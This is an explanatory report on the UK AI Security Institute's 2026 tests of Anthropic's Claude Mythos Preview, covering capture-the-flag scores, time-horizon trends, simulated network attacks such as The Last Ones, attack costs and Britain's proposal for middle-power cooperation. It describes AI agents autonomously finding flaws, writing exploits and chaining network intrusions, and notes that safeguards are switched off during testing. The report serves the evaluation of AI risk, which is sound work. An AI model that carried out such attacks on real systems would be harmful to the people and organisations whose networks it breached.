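# The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos and Britain's proposal to work with other middle powers on AI security

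## The Institute, the model and the events of April 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and found it better at attacking computer systems than any model AISI had evaluated before. On 28 April the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, cited that finding when she proposed closer work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. How much the finding can support the proposal depends partly on what kind of body AISI is and on what terms it gets access to models.

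### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to a smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined its purpose as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers had two reasons for putting this work inside the state. Companies already tested their own models, but they had no common standard and outsiders could not check the results. Tests that bear on national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

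The founding paper also says that the Institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

Labour promised in its election manifesto binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year after taking office, it had still not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, had postponed it. He said he wanted a more comprehensive package, but according to Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, some people suspected he also wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration.

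Access to models therefore depends on developers' goodwill. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect the Institute and that "that is why it has early access", according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, however, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Some MPs want vetting to be compulsory. In the Commons in May, Anneliese Dodds said that pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and she pointed to calls for mandatory vetting, as Westminster Brief records. Ministers have continued to ask developers to cooperate rather than compel them. When the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November 2026 that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping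 point, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Within those limits, AISI has built up considerable access. It began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, and late in 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI's posts describe continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2025), a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). A separate agreement that the British government announced with Anthropic in February 2025 concerned the use of AI for economic growth.

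That announcement came on 14 February 2025, the same day Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the Institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

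Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which lists biased outputs and effects on democracy among the first testing priorities. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The new name made little difference to the work on hacking, though. The original list of things to test included aid to cyber-criminals and loss of human control over AI, which the Institute still studies.

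The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year and calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI. The Institute also has close links to the top of government. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in April 2026, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the time. She stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

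AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, since the reorganisation of late July 2026, though reports from that autumn disagree about which department it belongs to. In April it was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kendall ran and where Kanishka Narayan, a former technology investor, was the junior minister for AI. Burnham took office on 20 July, dismissed Kendall and dissolved the department. He kept Narayan as AI minister and gave him the right to attend Cabinet, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The government announced AISI's transfer on 21 July and explained it the next day in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

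No exact date for the handover appears there, but the UK government's web page *AI Security Institute* now reads "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office", and by September the Cabinet Office was answering journalists' questions about the Institute. The confusion probably comes from the Institute's own home page, which in October still placed it in the abolished department. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament AISI would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This is consistent with the government page, because the new office contains both Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

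### The vocabulary of hacking tests

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, had one for 27 years that let a stranger crash a machine just by connecting to it. An *exploit* is a working attack that uses such a flaw, in this case a specially built message that crashes the machine. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, because finding a weakness and turning it into an attack are separate skills. A flaw that the maker does not yet know of, or has not yet fixed, is a *zero-day vulnerability*. Once a fix is published, it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack any machine whose owner has not installed the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the time between a fix's publication and its installation the "patch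 gap".

An *AI agent* is a model that repeatedly takes a step with a software tool, looks at the result and chooses the next step, without a person guiding each one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model this way to search for security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and told the model in a paragraph to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and worth attention.

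Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Developers charge by the token, and testers use tokens to limit how long a model may work. In its largest tests of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used all of them would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many were read and how many were written.

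AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In a *capture-the-flag task*, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag), such as a secret line of text in a locked file on a badly built website. Each task tests one or a few skills. A *cyber range* is a simulated network where the model must link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

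Developers also add *safeguards* to their public models, meaning training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block its answers. Testers who want to know what a model can do often test it with the *safeguards switched off*, because otherwise a model that refuses to write an attack would get the same score as one that doesn't know how. These results measure the model's ability, but not how much of that ability an ordinary customer could use.

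### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said then that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the company described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

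The bigger change was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by the morning.

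Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and acting independently. If they are right, every company that improves its models at programming is also moving towards models that can hack, even if it doesn't intend to.

These were a developer's statements about its own product, and at first outsiders could check very few of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. For some, it instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that let readers confirm later that nobody has altered it. This is why AISI's tests drew so much attention. The Institute had early access and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete "The Last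 Ones" from start to finish, though on a network with no active defenders. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read weblog, took the report as independent support for Anthropic's claims. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* concluded more guardedly that the danger was real "if more bounded than the company has implied".

Anthropic's case for holding the model back depends on timing. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding bugs did. In the short run, attackers could gain if developers release such models carelessly, because the flaws already exist and take time to fix. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and then combine them into complete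 attacks. Anthropic also had no safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. Two months later, the company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it still had none and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws in their own software before others had similar tools. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious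 flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In October it made the project part of a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

So a private company decided who could protect themselves first. Schneier and Lie (2026) objected to this in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, arguing that a technology that can find thousands of flaws in systems everyone depends on should not be governed "solely by the internal judgment of its creators ...". Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. It also reported that it had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and wrote of the need for "the US and its allies" to keep a decisive lead in AI. This left open how much an allied government would be told, and when.

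### Middle powers

A *middle power* is a country with significant economic and diplomatic influence that is not a superpower. In AI, the term effectively means any capable country other than the United States and China, which build nearly all of the most advanced models. There is no official list, but Kendall named France, Germany and Canada in April, and DW also counts Finland.

People were using the phrase because of a speech that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Donald Trump had talked of making Canada the 51st American state. In *The Old Order is Not Coming Back*, Carney (2026) described a "rupture in the world order" in which great powers act without constraint, but he argued that countries like his own "aren't powerless". He said they could compete with one another for a great power's favour or combine to create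 a third path. He wanted them to combine, and to do more than build higher walls around themselves.

Carney was talking about the international order as a whole. Carrying his argument over to AI security takes a further step, because the countries that combine need to have something the great powers and their companies want. Britain's candidate in April 2026 was AISI's skill at testing models. The month went as follows:

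- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- About 11 April: Narayan, the AI minister, speaks publicly about AISI's finding.
- 13 April: AISI publishes its results.
- 28 April: Kendall cites them in proposing closer work with other middle powers.

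## Tests of separate hacking skills

AISI's results of 13 April began with capture-the-flag tasks, on which Mythos Preview was among the best models of the spring but not far ahead of the others. AISI also uses these tasks to estimate how fast models' hacking ability is growing, and Kendall quoted a doubling figure of that kind in her April speech.

### The capture-the-flag suite

The suite had 95 tasks at the end of April 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and 96 by July. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to solve them, as explained in a footnote to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but not much about security. Expert tasks typically require more than ten years' experience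 in the field.

Some tasks require reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Others involve breaking into a website or defeating badly built encryption. AISI developed the harder tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks include writing exploits for errors in how a program handles memory and unpacking disguised malware.

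AISI gives each recent model five attempts at every task and averages the success rates across a level, so a task that the model solves three times out of five counts as 0.6. The score is the chance that one attempt at a typical task succeeds. An attacker who could try several times would do better, at least on tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

The token limit for each attempt is 20 times higher on the two harder levels.

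| Level | Experience a person typically needs | Tokens per attempt | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 2.5 million | about 95% |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 50 million | about 93% |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 50 million | 73% |

The AI Security Institute stated the expert score in its text and showed the rest on charts. The approximate figures for the lower levels come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks, probably because of the token limits. Scores from the upper and lower halves of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

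### Why Mythos Preview's lead was small

The two easier levels can't show which model is best, because several models solve nearly all the tasks. The Decoder places Mythos Preview in a top group with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Models had more room to improve on the expert tasks. On 30 April AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at them. The Decoder reported that in the same comparison Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Mythos Preview was a real improvement over GPT-5.4, by about 16 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 had caught up within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

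The difference between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, is too small to show which is better. All four percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. If that count is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. AISI's earlier figure of 73% for Mythos Preview would be about 77 successes, about five more, and a repeat of the test or a small change in the tasks could explain that difference.

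Some people took the close result as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded, more worryingly, that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Both interpretations depend on the tests having compared the models at their best, which they probably didn't do for Mythos Preview.

AISI had run its first tests on an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before development had finished. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners was much stronger at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, including AISI's, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The later Mythos Preview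 was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Epoch AI's estimates are rough. Its 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage came from newer tests on which no model was near the maximum score. This supports the view that AISI's capture-the-flag tasks had become too easy to reveal a large difference, though it doesn't show how large the difference was.

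Capture-the-flag tasks also don't test whether a model can combine skills. A model that is only slightly better at each step can get much further through a long attack, because it has to succeed at every step. If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps and cannot retry, it finishes about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. AISI's simulated networks, such as The Last Ones, directly test the ability to combine skills.

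### The claim about April 2025

AISI wrote that no model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. The rise from there to Mythos Preview's 73% score reflects a year of progress by several companies. GPT-5.4 was already solving about half of these tasks.

Models also started from a low base at expert level. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first success to 2025, and the government's press release about the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, refers to a model completing "an expert level cyber task", in the singular. Progress was just as quick on apprentice tasks, where the success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the same press release. Mythos Preview's score of about 85% continues that rise.

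Whether a model can complete a task depends partly on how long testers let it work. AISI and Irregular argued in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In related work by AISI, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Some older models might therefore have completed an expert task with a bigger budget. But budgets probably do not explain most of the rise, because AISI finds that newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

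"Expert-level" describes the tasks, not the model as a whole. A person with ten years' experience also has to choose targets, avoid detection and recover when something unexpected happens. Capture-the-flag tasks test little of this, and a score of 73% on them doesn't mean the model is 73% as good as an expert.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Success rates are poorly suited to tracking progress over several years, because they stop rising once a model solves every task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May 2026, used a different measure, the *time horizon*. This is how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, for a model to complete it at a chosen success rate. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and has four steps.

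1. **Find out how long each task takes a person.** AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. **Fit a curve of success against length.** The model attempts all the tasks, with 2.5 million tokens for each. It usually does worse on longer ones, and the curve describes how quickly its success rate falls.
3. **Read off the 80% point.** This is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes.
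4. **Fit a trend through the best models.** AISI plots the horizon of each model that was the most capable of its time and fits an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

METR's version of the second step uses a logistic curve. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, and a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

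Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model worked. It is an average over a particular collection of tasks. Some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, and some slow ones are easy, so Sonnet 4.5 may complete some tasks above its horizon. AISI limits its claim to tasks similar to those in its suite.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, divide 12 months by it and raise 2 to that power:

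- Doubling every 8 months gives 1.5 doublings a year, or growth of about 2.8-fold.
- Doubling every 4.7 months gives about 2.55 doublings a year, or growth of about 5.9-fold.

A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be 8 times its original length at the slower rate and about 34 times at the faster one. Which rate is right affects how soon a government needs to prepare.

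The two estimates do not show that progress sped up between November and February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the 8-month figure, tracks models from early 2023. The February estimate leaves out the slower early period because it starts in late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the *Trends Report*, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take and called 8 months an upper bound, so the doubling time could already have been shorter.

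Other estimates support the faster rate for recent years. AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or about 7.2-fold growth a year. Writing software is a broader skill than hacking, but the two are related. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. It also found faster growth in recent years, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

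AISI checked whether its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't reveal errors that affect every model, such as wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people. But studies with different tasks and experts have also shown the horizon doubling roughly every four to six months, so a flaw in AISI's suite is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

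### Models that outgrow the test

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI could not say how far above, or whether they had started a new, faster trend.

This is because the second step of the method, finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, requires tasks that the model fails. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. With no failures on the longest tasks, the results fit a horizon of 15 hours about as well as one of several days.

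Six tasks are also too few to establish a high success rate. A model that always solved 80% of tasks of this length and never solved the other 20% would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving six randomly chosen tasks (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). AISI had timed people on only a few of the six, so the tasks' lengths are also uncertain. CyberScoop's headline, *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability*, therefore claims too much. The two models had reached the end of one suite, but they did not complete some of AISI's other tests every time.

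AISI keeps the token limit low, at 2.5 million, so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without the limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes models look weaker than they are. AISI explained in a later analysis that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model may therefore fail only because it ran out of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, for instance, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

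That analysis covered 11 leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026. When AISI allowed larger token budgets, it found both greater ability and faster progress. The 4.7-month figure therefore measures progress under a tight limit, and progress without one has probably been faster. Well-funded attackers could exceed AISI's limit, but they would have to pay for the extra tokens needed to reach the longer horizons.

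The suite remains useful for testing models that are behind the leading ones. In July 2026 AISI used 70 of the tasks to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Across its hacking tests, AISI estimated that open models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so this gap is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use similar abilities freely. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result did not show whether open models would match the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

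Testers can also combine several sets of tasks, as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, did that month in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their method, which draws on the statistics of school examinations, puts models on a common scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Testers can add harder tasks to the scale as models learn to solve the old ones. The scores still depend on the quality of the tasks. The score for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came from a single set of 41 tasks, and the two institutes gave it a wider margin of error than the others.

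Private testers have had the same problem. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). By late 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks "useless". The company sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Irregular's results are consistent with it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both did well on many of its single-skill challenges, but that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on long scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol.

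By December 2026 AISI was relying on a much harder simulated network to judge the newest models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had written that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and that progress had still exceeded them.

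## Simulated attacks on whole networks

An intruder who gets into one machine on a network usually has to find other machines and gain wider permissions before reaching anything valuable. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can do this. Mythos Preview stood out on one of them, The Last Ones, in April 2026.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The company network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections with limited traffic between them. AISI arranged the network's weaknesses into a chain of 32 steps. Cooling Tower has 7 steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

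On both ranges, AISI starts the model inside the network, as if it had already broken in, then tells it to attack and gives it no further help. An attempt ends when the model reaches the final objective or uses up its tokens, 100 million in the largest tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns only whether it has finished the whole task, not whether any single step was right. A long attempt also produces more text than a model can read at once, so in tests of this kind the model writes a summary to replace the older parts.

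AISI scores each attempt by the number of steps completed and averages the scores over all attempts, so a failed attempt still gets credit for the steps it completed. AISI also reports how many attempts reached the end.

Some steps take longer than others, so a count of completed steps can make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced the two ranges, the best single attempt at The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would have taken a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack (43%). AISI's later posts estimate 20 hours for the whole attack.

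The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, which was harder, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no attempt got past the third.

### The results of April and May 2026

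In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, as many as the best single attempt in the earlier paper. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview finished, getting past the point where the others stopped. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

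The failures also seem to have been concentrated at a few difficult steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten, and its failed attempts would end after 12 steps on average. The failed attempts in the test ended after about 18. If a few hard steps in the later part of the chain stop most attempts, a modest improvement at those steps could greatly increase the number of completions.

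Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. The AI Security Institute pointed out that the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint of the same model. On 13 May, AISI reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. When Kendall made her speech on 28 April, the only published results for Mythos Preview were for the earlier, weaker version.

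| Model | The Last Ones, completed | 95% interval for the true rate | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

### How much ten attempts can establish

The intervals in the table are wide because ten attempts are very few. They come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for estimating a success rate from a small number of trials. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

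(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this gives 11% to 60%, so AISI's results are compatible with the first checkpoint completing The Last Ones about one time in nine or more than half the time.

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap from 31% to 60%. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it helps to compare the counts directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the later one would still get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, so these counts are not enough to conclude that the model had improved. The same calculation applies to the later checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5.

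Even the comparison with Opus 4.6 is weaker than it looks, because if Mythos Preview's first checkpoint and Opus 4.6 had been equally good, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

Other evidence makes it more likely that both improvements are real. Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, a measure that includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. The best additional evidence for the later checkpoint is that it completed Cooling Tower, a separate network with a different kind of target, three times, while the first checkpoint never did. The later checkpoint was also well ahead on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. These results make it very likely that the later checkpoint was better, but they don't show that it was twice as good.

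The intervals show how much luck could affect repeated attempts at the same network, but they don't account for differences between networks. A company's real network would have different weaknesses, so a model that completes The Last Ones 60% of the time might break into another network of the same size every time or never. AISI had only two ranges in the spring, which it gave as a reason to treat comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks.

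### What a larger token budget buys

The ranges paper found that models get further through a range when they can use more tokens, with each doubling of the token limit adding about the same number of steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of a little under two steps per doubling. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to reach the average of 22 steps that Mythos Preview reached with 100 million.

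An attacker needs only more money, not more skill, to use a larger budget. But the returns diminish quickly, because each additional step costs more than the one before. The number of tokens needed also rises steeply with the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work.

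It is less clear how far the gains continue. In April AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably improve beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues, who analysed the later checkpoint, found that its progress levelled off before the token limit, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. They counted a model as levelling off if the last doubling of the budget implied a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase, about a third of a step on this range. By the same measure, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different versions of Mythos Preview. The later version's failed attempts probably needed something other than more tokens.

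Each attempt probably costs much less than $2,500, the minimum at Anthropic's basic prices for Mythos Preview. In July AISI reported that a 100-million-token range attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. This is also well below those models' basic prices, probably because most of the tokens in a long attempt are earlier text that the model rereads, for which developers charge much less. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which suggests roughly $425 for a full attempt.

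Irregular proposed a better measure for an attacker, the *cost per success*, which AISI describes as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $425 an attempt, it would be about $1,400 with 3 successes in 10 attempts and about $700 with 6. These are rough upper estimates, because a successful attempt stops before it uses the whole budget. Even at $1,400, work that would take an expert 20 hours costs the equivalent of $70 an hour.

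Open-weight models were cheaper still but didn't get as far. GLM-5.2, the best of those that AISI tested in July, cost about $46 per attempt and reached about the same point as Opus 4.5. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty keeping to a plan over a long task.

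An attacker can also try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If its success rate is 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still 44%. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence for the attacker beyond the tokens used, which was true on AISI's ranges but would often be false on a real network.

### The missing defences

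AISI stated the main limits of its April test. The model started with access to the network, so the test did not cover breaking in from outside. No defenders were watching, and the range lacked defensive software that companies often have. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

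These limits matter because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If defenders had even a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. A model that completes an undefended range 30% of the time would then succeed about 6% of the time. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows how much a result can depend on detection, which the test left out.

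Some evidence suggests that models have trouble avoiding detection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, included defences on individual machines. Models could sometimes alter their attack code to get past these defences, but they left warning signals when under pressure from defenders. Their results also varied greatly between attempts, and they had trouble with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

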